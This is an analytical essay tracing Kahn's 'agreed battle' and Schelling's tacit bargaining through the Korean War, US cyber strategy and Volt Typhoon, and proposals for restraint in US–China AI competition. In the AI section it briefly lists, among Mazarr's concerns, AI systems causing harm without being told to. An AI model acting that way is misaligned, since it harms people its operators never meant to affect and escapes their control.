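# Herman Kahn's "agreed battle" and tacit limits in AI competition

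## What Kahn meant by an agreed battle, and how Schelling explained such limits

An agreed battle is a conflict in which both sides in effect accept limits on how they fight, whether or not they have ever discussed those limits. The term comes from *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn's study of how crises between nuclear powers grow into wars and how small wars grow into large ones. Kahn was a physicist turned strategist who worked at the RAND Corporation before he helped found the Hudson Institute in 1961. The book is best known for its "escalation ladder". It discusses the agreed battle much less, and the index to the 2017 edition lists the term on four pages, all near the front.

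The idea of an agreed battle belongs to the study of limited war. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy much of the other, yet they still had quarrels and used force or backed others who did. Strategists called a war limited when the parties left some available weapons, targets or territory out of the fighting. Such limits need explaining, because the enemies distrust each other and no court can enforce restraint. In *The Concept of Escalation*, Kahn (1970) argued that either side could usually win the local fight by trying harder, provided the other did not match the increase, and that the extra effort would often be small compared with what was at stake. Governments therefore hold back because they fear the other side's response, rather than because of the effort escalation would take.

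### The definition and what it leaves out

Kahn credited the phrase to Max Singer, a lawyer and fellow founder of the Hudson Institute. *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller, 2018), which applies the idea to cyberspace as "agreed competition", quotes the definition from a footnote early in Kahn's book. Kahn held that two sides in an escalating conflict have an agreement if both are holding something back, even if nobody has spelled it out and neither side understands it well. He added that the word doesn't imply that they fully share an understanding, intend to keep to the limits indefinitely, or have made a conscious quid pro quo.

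This kind of agreement requires very little. For example, two states might be fighting over a province. One keeps its bombers away from the other's ports because it hopes to trade through them after the war, and the other keeps its submarines in harbour because it is afraid of losing them. Neither has promised anything, either may change its mind next week, and their generals would describe the rules differently, but by Kahn's definition they are in an agreed battle. The definition also doesn't require the two sides to keep the same limits, and in practice they often don't.

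Kahn thought that states could learn the rules through repeated dealings, in which, as Fischerkeller quotes him, they come to recognise which moves are legitimate and which are escalatory. He distinguished three ways to escalate, or raise the level of the conflict. A side can increase the intensity, with more troops or a class of weapon it had held back, widen the area of the fighting, or compound the conflict by striking an ally or client of its opponent. (Two years earlier, Kahn (1963), in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, a Hudson Institute report for the Pentagon, had used "compound" more loosely, for any move made at a distance from the dispute or bringing in a new issue.) Kahn used "eruption" for a conflict breaking out of its accepted limits altogether.

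The ladder orders these possibilities into 44 rungs, from mere disagreement to all-out nuclear war. Kahn offered it as a convenient list of options. In a passage reprinted in a Hudson Institute digest of his writings, he stressed that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war and that governments need not follow any of them to the end. At intervals the ladder crosses a threshold, such as the first use of nuclear weapons or the first attack on a superpower's homeland. In a remark that bears directly on agreed battles, Kahn wrote in the 1963 report that a threshold's strength depends partly on whether the parties approach it slowly, which gives them a chance to establish the line, or cross it suddenly without knowing it was there.

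In an agreed battle, a government has two classes of strategy. It can seek an advantage within the rules by using the features of the present level of conflict, or it can exploit the opponent's fear that the conflict will leave that level. The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965), a sceptical review of Kahn's book, makes the same distinction between working with the elements of the crisis and manipulating levels of violence. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books focused on the second class and compared it to the teenage game of chicken.

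Kahn knew that the second class was dangerous. In the 1963 report he described two poker players who keep raising because each hopes to bluff the other out. The house takes a growing share of the pot. Once the pot passes a certain size, the house takes more than half, and even the winner loses. But at every turn it still seems worth adding a little more to recover part of what is already on the table. He thought the First World War had gone much like that.

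The two classes of strategy also depend on each other. A threat to leave the agreed battle frightens people only if everyone can see what its limits are.

### Schelling's account of how the rules form

Fischerkeller complains that Kahn said rivals can come to recognise the rules but never explained how. This is fair, if a little harsh, though Kahn did illustrate the difficulty well. In the 1963 report he retold a story then popular among arms controllers, in which two people fight a duel to the death with blowtorches in a warehouse full of dynamite. They would surely agree to leave the lights on, but they might still disagree about how many lights, where, and how bright, about whether each man may wear glasses, and about whether the one with sharper eyes should accept a handicap. Kahn used the story to argue that a negotiated contract can fail over such details however urgent the reasons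 for having one. He didn't explain how the duellists might come to leave the lights on without a contract.

Thomas Schelling, an economist and later a Nobel laureate who had worked on many of the same problems at RAND, did supply an explanation. It starts from puzzles he had tried on an informal sample of a few dozen people, which he describes in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). In each puzzle, a person tries to make the same choice as a partner he cannot talk to. In the simplest, both name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they name the same one. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails. Two people drawn from this sample would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they chose at random.

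In a harder puzzle, the two partners must try to meet in New York City on a given day without having arranged a place or time. Although the possible answers are almost endless, a majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everybody picked noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, one that stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to expect it. It need not be the best answer or a fair one. People pick noon only because it is the hour they think of first and know others think of first.

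Schelling also tried puzzles in which the players' interests diverge, as those of enemies do. In one of them, each player chooses heads or tails. If both choose heads, the first player gets $3 and the second gets $2. If both choose tails, the amounts are reversed, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything. No pair would have matched if every player had held out for his own $3, but 16 of 22 first players chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 second players, who accepted the smaller prize to get any prize at all. At those rates, about 58 per cent of pairings would match, which is slightly better than chance and well below the figure for the puzzle without a conflict of interest.

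These were informal games with small samples, and the players relied on shared background. Schelling noted that his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to New York run to Grand Central. People from elsewhere might have gone to the Empire State Building. So the experiments support the modest claim that people can coordinate without talking when they share a sense of what is conspicuous, even if the obvious answer favours one of them. They don't show how much of that sense Washington and Beijing shared in 1950.

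Schelling applied the idea to war as tacit bargaining, in which adversaries reach an understanding by acting and by interpreting each other's actions when open communication is missing or not trusted. He developed it in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages from it. In the book, Schelling argued that belligerents bargain over both the outcome of the war and how they fight it. Business rivals do something similar when they compete on advertising but not on price, as do street gangs that fight with fists and stones but not with knives. Such bargaining doesn't require goodwill, and in a 1960 essay that Fischerkeller quotes, Schelling went further, suggesting that enemies may find it hard to reach any real understanding unless they openly admit that they distrust each other.

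### Why stable limits are simple

Schelling reasoned that if each side can make proposals only through what it does and refrains from doing, the two sides cannot spell out detailed terms. A limit can therefore last only if it forms a recognisable pattern and rests on landmarks that both sides already know. For this reason, a difference in kind works better than a difference in degree, and "none" works better than "some".

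Schelling's first example was poison gas, which the main belligerents of the Second World War did not use against each other's armies. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning, and some of those rules might have been fairer. But each government could only guess which rule the other would propose, and a failed first attempt might have wrecked the chance of any limit. "No gas" was the one rule that both could find without discussion. The European powers had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas. Schelling thought the treaty gave them a rule they could choose to keep, but that the threat of gas in return enforced it, not their signatures.

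The same reasoning explains why "no nuclear weapons" should hold better than "only small ones". Suppose two enemies permit themselves small nuclear weapons against troops in the field. This leaves open how small the weapons must be, how close to a village they may fall, and whether allowing airfields as targets means allowing bridges too. Each question has several defensible answers, so neither side can predict where the other will stop, and each exception makes the next target look nearly as compelling as the last. Schelling granted that physics provides no dividing line between a small nuclear bomb and ordinary bombs with the same explosive power, but he thought this was irrelevant. Both sides can use the line as a limit because everybody knows the difference and knows that everybody else knows it.

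Kahn agreed with Schelling about the line. In the Hudson Institute digest, he writes that no other line in a war already under way is "so clear, so sanctified by convention". They differed slightly on what would happen after a breach. Schelling wrote that all-or-none distinctions have "a kind of virginity", which suggests that a single breach would spoil them. Kahn thought the first breach might leave everyone extraordinarily cautious, but that two or three would wear the threshold away, making runaway escalation more likely after the second or third than after the first. Both thought repair would be hard. Kahn wrote that no legislature exists to set new rules, and that a government can seldom restore a convention once somebody has shattered it.

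Limits also grow stronger the longer they last. Schelling quoted President Johnson's 1964 remark that no nation had used an atomic weapon against another for nineteen years, and added that those nineteen years were part of the reason nations still held back. But Kahn warned that the longer the West declined to think seriously about nuclear use, the more likely it was to let its nuclear forces develop weaknesses that might tempt the Soviet Union.

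### The Korean War

Korea was Schelling's main case. North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel in June 1950, and an American-led force under the United Nations flag came to the South's defence. That autumn the UN force crossed the parallel and advanced towards the Chinese border at the Yalu River. China then entered the war with a large army and pushed the UN force back. The front settled near the middle of the peninsula in 1951, and the fighting ended with an armistice in 1953.

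Within its bounds the war was savage, and Schelling compared the density of fire to that of the world wars. But the bounds were there. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu or anywhere else in China, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons. The other side did not attack American ships at sea, except with shore batteries, or the American bases in Japan. Nor, he wrote, did it bomb anything in the South, above all the port of Pusan, through which the American army drew its supplies. (That last item is slightly too clean, because small communist aircraft did make nuisance raids at night around Seoul and Inchon. They did not grow into a bombing campaign.)

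The two lists differ, as Kahn's definition allows. Each side kept a sanctuary, but in a different place and for different reasons. Each could also check the other's conduct without asking. The Chinese could see every day that no bombs fell on Manchuria, and the Americans could see ships unloading unharmed at Pusan. The Yalu was an especially good line because it was both a river and a national border.

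Other limits in the Korean War failed. Both sides crossed the 38th parallel, though it was very conspicuous, and China eventually entered the war. Kahn and Schelling explained China's entry differently. In Kahn's account, the Americans first restored what the invasion had changed, then went further by trying to take the North. Beijing may have seen this as a fresh escalation and entered the war to undo it, at least far enough to recover North Korea. Schelling thought Beijing acted from tactical need, to stop the conquest of all Korea, and not because an American breach had released it from an obligation to stay out.

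On either reading, China preferred a larger war to the outcome it faced within the existing limits. The 38th parallel was easy to see, but it did not hold as a limit, even though China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had warned through the Indian ambassador in early October 1950 that China would act if American troops crossed it. Washington discounted the warning. A focal point shows rivals where they might stop, but whether they want to stop there depends on what they stand to lose by stopping.

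### Was there a bargain at all?

A sceptic can accept all of these facts and still deny that anybody was bargaining. China had hardly any navy in 1950, so it may have left American ships at sea alone only because it could not attack them. The United States had its own reasons not to use nuclear weapons, including its allies' alarm and its wish to save the stockpile for a possible war in Europe. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) examines the many factors that might lead a state to refrain from nuclear use or to limit it, and its author warns that nobody can credibly predict which of them will matter in a future conflict. If restraint has so many sources, an observer who sees two sides holding back should be slow to infer a deal.

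This objection doesn't refute Kahn's definition, which never required an exchange. But if any two-sided restraint counts as an agreed battle, the phrase describes the restraint without explaining it, and gives no reason to expect it to last once either side's private motives change.

Schelling made a stronger claim, which can be tested. If the limits are conditional, a breach by one side should lead the other to breach them too. He had some evidence for this. Syrian artillery had often shelled Israeli military outposts, and Israel had answered with ground fire. When the Syrians shelled civilians in late 1964, Israel departed from its usual response and sent aircraft to silence the guns. Schelling had heard that Israel did this partly to answer one departure from routine with another. He also observed that soldiers who refused to spare enemies who surrendered had usually expected no mercy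 themselves.

Korea is harder to use as a test of tacit limits than it looks, because both sides mostly kept the central ones and nobody saw what a breach would have brought. When China did enter the war, the United States still did not bomb Manchuria, which suggests that one limit could fail without ending the others. The evidence for deliberate restraint is stronger on the American side than on the other. Chinese fighters flew from airfields just across the Yalu that American bombers could easily have reached, and the Americans lost aircraft and crews because they left those airfields alone. Fear of a wider war, which Kahn placed at the centre of escalation, can explain that choice.

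### Who is reading the signals?

The Harvard Crimson's reviewer complained instead that Kahn ignored who fights whom, where and why, and so removed himself from conflict as it usually exists. Kahn had said almost as much himself in the 1963 report. He listed the objections that theories of escalation made governments look too rational and neglected the uncertainty about how one side would interpret the other's moves. He granted that these objections were serious but said he would "continue the misemphasis" for the time being. He also described how one government might make a defensive move that the other mistakes for an aggressive one. The other's response then seems to confirm the first government's fears, and the process continues until conflict erupts without anyone having decided to escalate.

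Even Korea did not fit the picture of two players, since "the enemy" in Schelling's account was North Korea, China and, behind them, the Soviet Union, and Vietnam fitted it less well. In August 1964 American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese targets in response to reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Schelling admired the raid as a message, calling it an "expressive bit of repartee". *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002) sets this praise beside a cooler comment from *On Escalation*, in which Kahn feared that Tonkin and the Cuban missile crisis had given some policy-makers more confidence in their skill and control than was justified.

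Kahn had the stronger argument here. Schelling said that North Vietnam and China were the most important audience, and he supposed that even they might have found the raid fitting. But the second of the two attacks, which set off the raid, almost certainly never happened, as a historian at the US National Security Agency later concluded. Leaders in Hanoi who knew they had not ordered that attack had no reason to see the raid as a measured reply to it.

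*Vietnam and Limited War Theory* attributes to Robert Osgood, another leading theorist of the period, the view that limited war was essentially a diplomatic instrument for bargaining with the enemy. Earlier students of limited war had treated it as a variety of combat. Any government that uses bombing to send a message has to assume that someone on the other side is receiving it, and in Vietnam the other side included Hanoi, the insurgents in the South, and patrons in Beijing and Moscow. The limits in Korea were much easier to recognize, because a Chinese commander could see that the bombs were falling only south of the river without working out what Washington meant.

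## Agreed competition in cyberspace, and the dispute over it

In 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs American military operations on computer networks, adopted a strategy called persistent engagement. Its units would contest rivals continuously, as close as possible to the source of hostile activity, instead of waiting to respond to each intrusion. Some policymakers and academics feared this would set off a spiral of retaliation. Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, adapted Kahn's agreed battle to argue that this fear was misplaced.

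### The argument from constant contact

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, start from the fact that computer networks are interconnected. An army behind its own border is out of contact with most other armies most of the time, but a state that depends on the internet is always within reach of every rival, a condition they call constant contact. Its networks hold secrets worth stealing and always contain some exploitable flaw, and rivals can keep coming back because the system as a whole survives each theft. One stolen design changes little, but Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that years of such gains can shift the balance of power without a war.

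They also gave reasons for stopping short of war. A war fought through networks would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains. And an operation that did as much harm as an armed attack would let the victim claim self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and reply with conventional weapons. They concluded that America's rivals had, through their behaviour, established an "agreed competition" with the armed-attack threshold as its ceiling. But only the Article 51 argument explains why the limit would be at that threshold, and it depends on what the victim could do outside cyberspace.

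In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) distinguish this ceiling from the rules of conduct beneath it. They think states already tacitly accept the ceiling, while the rules are "still in a formative phase". They deny that the United States has agreed to Chinese theft of intellectual property, Russian interference in elections, or North Korean theft through SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international transfers.

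Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, thought the space for permitted competition was very small. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) replied in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'* that states had ruled out very little below the ceiling. Their best example of an emerging limit was that North Korea steals currency but doesn't tamper with the currency's integrity, a step that could undermine the global financial system. But a state that steals money to spend it has its own reason to protect the currency's value, so this is weak evidence of a bargain.

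### Counting systems and actors

The 2018 paper also reworked Kahn's ways of escalating. Widening, which for Kahn meant fighting over a larger area, here means affecting more systems. Compounding, which for Kahn meant drawing in allies or clients, here means damaging, stealing from or merely passing through the systems of a greater number of other actors. The paper treats both as ordinary competition. Escalation comes through intensification, which means making effects more frequent, longer, more visible or more damaging. Physical damage exceeds the limit of agreed competition.

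The authors' example is the Chinese campaign that stole data on American military aircraft, including the F-35 fighter. The hackers targeted contractors and agencies inside and outside the United States. Each additional network they entered widened the campaign, and each additional company or agency compounded it. The authors expected the stolen data to make foreign weapons cheaper and quicker to develop and to help engineers design countermeasures. Counting networks and targets makes a campaign easier to follow but doesn't measure its importance, since one contractor's files may be worth more than those of a hundred others.

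States have sometimes exceeded the ceiling. The paper cites Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and a hack that wrecked equipment at a German steel mill. It also cites a 2008 pipeline explosion in Turkey, though later investigators doubted that hackers caused it. None of these cases led to extended escalation, and the authors infer that states can manage escalation and return to competing. The steel mill is weak evidence for this because nobody has publicly established who attacked it, and a victim that can't name its attacker has little opportunity to escalate.

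### Norms from action, and the 2015 pledge

In his November 2018 paper, Fischerkeller explained how the rules form by drawing on Schelling's argument that rivals learn limits more from what the other side does than from what its diplomats sign. Schelling's examples included American bomber patrols during the Cold War, which stayed on the near side of lines that the Soviet Union could probably recognise and monitor. As far as Schelling knew, the United States communicated this rule simply by keeping to it. In Fischerkeller's account, persistent engagement would work the same way in cyberspace, with each operation and counter-operation showing what a state will do and what it will resist.

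By this standard, American policy was poor. In December 2015 the White House told Congress that it would remain "ambiguous on thresholds", and its sanctions orders referred to "significant" disruption, which is a matter of degree. Fischerkeller offered examples of clearer limits: no use of botnets (networks of hijacked devices) and no operations against the global financial infrastructure or the systems that control nuclear weapons.

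Fischerkeller's main evidence against negotiation is the September 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi that neither country would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. American officials later reported that hackers based in China were still stealing from companies, universities and defence firms. Fischerkeller argued that the pledge failed because explicit bargaining was the wrong process for this kind of competition, not because American diplomats had bargained badly.

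The case shows that a public promise between two leaders failed to end the theft, but not that tacit bargaining would have done better, since nobody tried that instead. The breach is also less clear than Fischerkeller's account suggests. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, count the fall in Chinese commercial theft among the steepest drops in hostile activity on record, citing former American officials and the security company FireEye. They credit sustained political pressure, which began well before the pledge. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, so the pledge may partly have confirmed a change already under way.

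The line the presidents chose was also hard to apply. Their pledge prohibited theft for commercial advantage but not for military or intelligence purposes. An American investigator who finds a stolen engine design can't tell whether it went to an air force laboratory or an airliner manufacturer, and in China it might go to both. Schelling would have expected such a line to fail whether it was written or tacit.

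### Miller and Pollard's objections

James Miller, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, and Neal Pollard, a former intelligence officer, supported persistent engagement but wanted to drop the accompanying idea of agreed competition. They found four flaws in that idea in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Miller and Pollard, 2019). Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) replied two months later in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition*.

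Miller and Pollard objected first that the concept separates cyberspace from the politics that drive it. Iran's attacks on Western banks and on the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012–2013 were partly a response to Stuxnet and to sanctions. North Korea hacked Sony over a film about killing its leader, and the hack came with threats of violence against cinemas. Fischerkeller and Harknett agreed that states combine cyber operations with other tools, but said they had never meant the concept to describe those other tools. They added that the quiet theft rivals carry out every day matters most, even when it is unlikely to cause escalation. That is a fair reason to study theft, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the Iranian case. If Iran was responding to sanctions, nobody can tell from the cyber record alone whether it was keeping to a limit.

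The next worry was that officials who thought of cyberspace as a separate contest might answer hacks only with hacks and neglect sanctions, indictments or diplomacy. The authors had the stronger argument here. They replied that Washington already used such tools, and they saw no reason why their concept would discourage that. When the 2015 pledge failed to stop the theft permanently, for example, Washington indicted Chinese nationals, intelligence officers and a state-owned company.

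Miller and Pollard also objected to the term "agreed competition". They thought "egregious" a more accurate word than "agreed" for theft and election meddling, and feared that calling such acts competition would suggest to allies and enemies that they were acceptable. They would reserve the term for contests in which the parties accept common rules, such as lawful trade. Proponents of the term answered that "agreed" is a description, not an endorsement, and that states "do not have to like this game". This is consistent with Kahn's definition, which did not require approval. But Miller and Pollard were worried about how governments would hear the phrase, and most governments will not know Kahn's definition.

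Finally, they doubted that the competition would become safe over time. They argued that a rule against hacking elections is of little use if Russia can sabotage them through paid insiders, and that states cheat even on signed agreements. Russian ships and aircraft, for example, had manoeuvred dangerously despite a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that a rival's move to other methods would be a sign that persistent engagement was working, and that cheating was a problem for every kind of agreement. The second answer is reasonable, but the first is less reassuring, because a government that can no longer steal a blueprint by hacking loses very little if it can get the same blueprint by bribing an engineer.

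A disagreement about deterrence underlies these four points. The authors had argued that deterrence doesn't suit competition below the ceiling. Yet in their reply to Smeets they accepted that a state that kept losing might resort to war, and that the winner should therefore hold back. Miller and Pollard pointed out that this is deterrence. In June the authors said that American military strength helps to deter rivals from crossing the armed-attack threshold. This concession means that the ceiling rests partly on the American arsenal and not only on the structure of networks. States that couldn't hurt each other outside cyberspace would have less reason to respect the ceiling.

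### The rival reading: an intelligence contest

Another group of scholars thinks cyber conflict is mostly spying. In a 2020 debate in *Policy Roundtable*, introduced by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, the political scientist Joshua Rovner described the five parts of an intelligence contest. Rivals collect secrets, exploit them for practical gain, undermine each other's morale and institutions, sabotage each other's intelligence services, and put assets in place in case of war. Spies did all of this long before computers. If Rovner is right, states may not need to bargain over new limits, because they inherited working customs from espionage.

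Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that scale had made it a different kind of activity. They cited a UN panel's estimate that North Korea had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes through cyber theft and related schemes, and the hundreds or thousands of companies that Chinese hackers had targeted. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto had argued that deception is hard to scale up, because the most valuable targets are the hardest to fool and each intrusion takes separate work. Both camps expect most operations to stay below armed conflict, so the fact that most do doesn't show which camp is right.

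Secrecy makes tacit bargaining difficult on either reading. According to a critique published by Lawfare, cyber operations must usually conceal both the activity and who is behind it. Both sides could see the limits in Korea, but a state that stays out of a rival's power grid leaves no evidence of its restraint, and a state that has entered one tries to hide it.

### What could break the limits, and what Volt Typhoon suggests

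In their February 2019 essay, Fischerkeller and Harknett named three dangers of their own. While the rules remain unsettled, some states may try to make seriously disruptive operations acceptable. A state that is unsure what is acceptable may also escalate without meaning to. And if one side keeps winning, a declining rival may decide that only armed conflict can reverse its losses.

This last danger is a problem for persistent engagement, because a strategy for gaining the initiative would become destabilising if it worked too well. The proposed remedy was for the more successful state to restrain itself. Miller and Pollard thought the United States would be foolish to limit its spying because a rival was worse at it. Washington's recent language doesn't suggest restraint either. Healey and Snyder quote a senior Pentagon official who said that the country "must dominate the cyber domain".

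The hardest recent test of agreed competition is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials attribute to the Chinese state. China denies involvement. According to Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, the group began entering critical infrastructure in Guam and the mainland United States in mid-2021, apparently to be able to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. In a joint advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (Australian Cyber Security Centre), American and allied agencies judged the group's choice of targets "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". In February 2026, The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reported that the security firm Dragos had found the group still attacking American utilities through 2025 and taking operational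 data from equipment there. The firm's chief executive said that some compromised sites would never be found.

American countermeasures have not ended such campaigns. In August 2026, the authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked internet-connected devices against key sectors and federal agencies for years, Jones (2026) reported in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*. Two months later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that Volt Typhoon had replaced its earlier network. Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the new network relied on a rapidly changing set of compromised devices and had helped the group get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The ban on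 botnets that Fischerkeller offered as a natural limit has not taken hold.

The ceiling seems to have held, since the access, theft and preparation these accounts describe all fall short of an armed attack. Miller and Pollard had observed in 2019 that states seemed to understand that hacking to gather intelligence or prepare for a future attack didn't warrant an escalatory response. Kahn's definition also allows for a side that expects to abandon the limits one day.

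But a ceiling defined by effects gives no guidance about access that has had no effect yet. If Chinese saboteurs had lived quietly in Pusan during the Korean War with explosives under the docks, American commanders would not have called the port a sanctuary, even before anything exploded. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might feel pressure to use its access before losing it, and Washington might mistake an ordinary spying operation for the first stage of an attack. The authors' second danger, unintended escalation, looks more serious in 2026 than it did in 2019.

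The prediction that contact would gradually clarify the rules has less support. Healey and Snyder find no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years of persistent engagement, and say that the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse. A defender of the policy could answer that Cyber Command may have secretly stopped the worst operations. Healey and Snyder also suspect that the rivals understand the competition differently. American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin saw the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records that journalists published, as an American operation to defame Russia, and that this was part of his reason for interfering in the 2016 election. If Moscow treats newspaper stories as attacks, it will learn little from American restraint on networks.

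Healey and Snyder also offer a simpler explanation for the ceiling. The great powers have avoided direct attacks of any kind on each other, so their restraint in cyberspace may simply reflect their restraint everywhere else. If so, that restraint would weaken as relations worsened, regardless of how the networks were structured.

Fischerkeller and Harknett have since given explicit statements a larger role. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), written with Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command, they urge the United States to declare which systems international law puts off limits and to back this declaration with cyber countermeasures. In *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, Perkovich (2022) admired the book's diagnosis but said it did not explain why Russia, Iran or North Korea would comply. He thought tacit bargaining was essential but "too ambiguous to rely upon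 alone".

### Where the concept stops

In their February 2019 essay, Fischerkeller and Harknett limited agreed competition to cyberspace because they tied it to interconnectedness, which they find only there. Borders separate states on land, at sea and in the air, so contact is episodic, and governments build forces to threaten with and hold in reserve. Outer space has no borders, but national satellite systems are not connected to one another. Fischerkeller and Harknett think states in all these domains have an incentive to seek advantage by escalating or threatening to escalate.

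Miller and Pollard dispute the premise that cyberspace is unusually continuous. They argue that classified networks and China's national firewall already divide it, and that the sea and air are, if anything, more continuous. If they are right, the concept of agreed competition can't rest on a special continuity even in cyberspace, the domain it was developed for.

The authors also distinguish agreed competition from the "gray zone", a common label for hostile acts between peace and declared war. Writers on the gray zone include the American occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1965–1966 as an example, but that operation involved more than 40,000 troops, people died, and it was far above the ceiling of agreed competition. The authors write that great-power rivalry as a whole might share a tacit floor and ceiling, but that it lacks the interconnectedness that discourages escalation in cyberspace.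 They therefore treat agreed competition as one component of that rivalry and think it applies only in a limited way to the rest.

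## Three views on how AI rivals should limit their competition

The Korean War ended roughly where it began, and hackers who steal a rival's designs don't expect to destroy the rival. Many writers on AI, however, fear a contest that one side could win for good. An AI system that could do AI research might help build a better system, which would help build a better one still, until a lead of a few months became a decisive advantage, one so large that rivals could no longer resist or catch up. In most versions of this scenario, the process ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence first might prefer to fight now.

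Some authors want the leading state to calm its rivals through its own behavior. Others want states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, and a third group wants a treaty with inspectors. Kahn's agreed battle is a useful way to compare these proposals, but the comparison is an interpretation. Some of these authors cite Kahn or Schelling, but on other points.

### Reassurance by the stronger side

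In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if it seemed about to pull far ahead. They aren't sure that a decisive advantage is technically possible, because the leader would have to reduce the harm from a nuclear counterattack to something it could bear. But rivals might believe it is possible anyway. The most important fear is that the United States would use its lead to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". A government that expected this might launch a preventive war, accepting the risk that it would become nuclear. Restraint, in their sense, means that the United States decides not to trample anyone even if it could, and persuades its rivals of this beforehand.

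Persuading them is difficult because America's present conduct is weak evidence of how it would act once other countries could no longer constrain it. Its intentions might also change, either because new leaders take office or because current ones find dominance more tempting as they get closer to it.

Patell and Guest borrow the idea of a costly signal from international relations theory: an action that is believable because it would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Neither spending money up front nor committing to keep spending works, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful government does. It would pay just as readily and trample its rivals later. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word is more promising, as is a deposit that the government gets back by keeping its word. Both make trampling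 less attractive if the penalty is larger than the gains from world domination, but few penalties are that large.

A calculation in the paper's appendix shows how much a rival's doubts matter. Suppose the rival would lose *c* in a preventive war and a larger amount *V* if America trampled it. It believes America is restrained now but has a probability *p* of turning aggressive later. Waiting then has an expected loss of *pV*, so the rival holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c/V*. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as fighting now, a chance of more than 10 per cent is enough to justify war. That low threshold is alarming because no president can promise what a successor will want. But the calculation assumes that America is certain to gain the advantage. If the rival thinks the chance of that is only one in four, it can tolerate a 40 per cent chance of later aggression. The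 authors therefore think restraint could work in realistic conditions, even though it looks hopeless in the worst case.

Their near-term measures are modest. Diplomats would keep repeating the assurances, which are easy to give but provide fresh evidence of American aims. Developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI models should behave. Presidents would appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress would get more say over wars and covert operations. The details would need care, because one earlier war-powers bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might not meet either condition.

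The stronger measures are a long way from current policy. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that are physically unable to fire first. Patell and Guest say the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

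The paper cites Schelling's paradox that a state may have to bind itself before it can restrain an opponent, but it doesn't cite Kahn. The result could still be an agreed battle by Kahn's definition, with unequal limits: America doesn't trample its rivals, and they don't attack America first. In Korea both sides observed their limits at the same time, and either could have answered a breach the next day. Here the rival must hold back now, while American restraint matters only later, when the rival may have lost the means to punish a breach. Good conduct alone can't solve that problem, which is why the authors turn to deposits and locks.

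China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written before the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, proposes a more reciprocal form of restraint. It responds to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software. Whenever a new model crossed a defined capability threshold, there would be a pause for defenders to catch up, and China would promise the same restraint if it took the lead. The two governments would have to negotiate the threshold, because neither could guess where the other would set it.

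### Resilient Equilibrium

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND starts from a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country take control. He worries more about separate dangers accumulating, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, AI-assisted attacks on power or water systems, and AI systems causing harm without being told to.

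His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. First, the United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress, and America would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. Second, America would gather the best possible intelligence on foreign AI programmes and emerging threats. Third, it would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Fourth, and most important to Mazarr, it would make itself hard to knock out by dispersing and protecting its AI infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing the public to cope with disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND researchers (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

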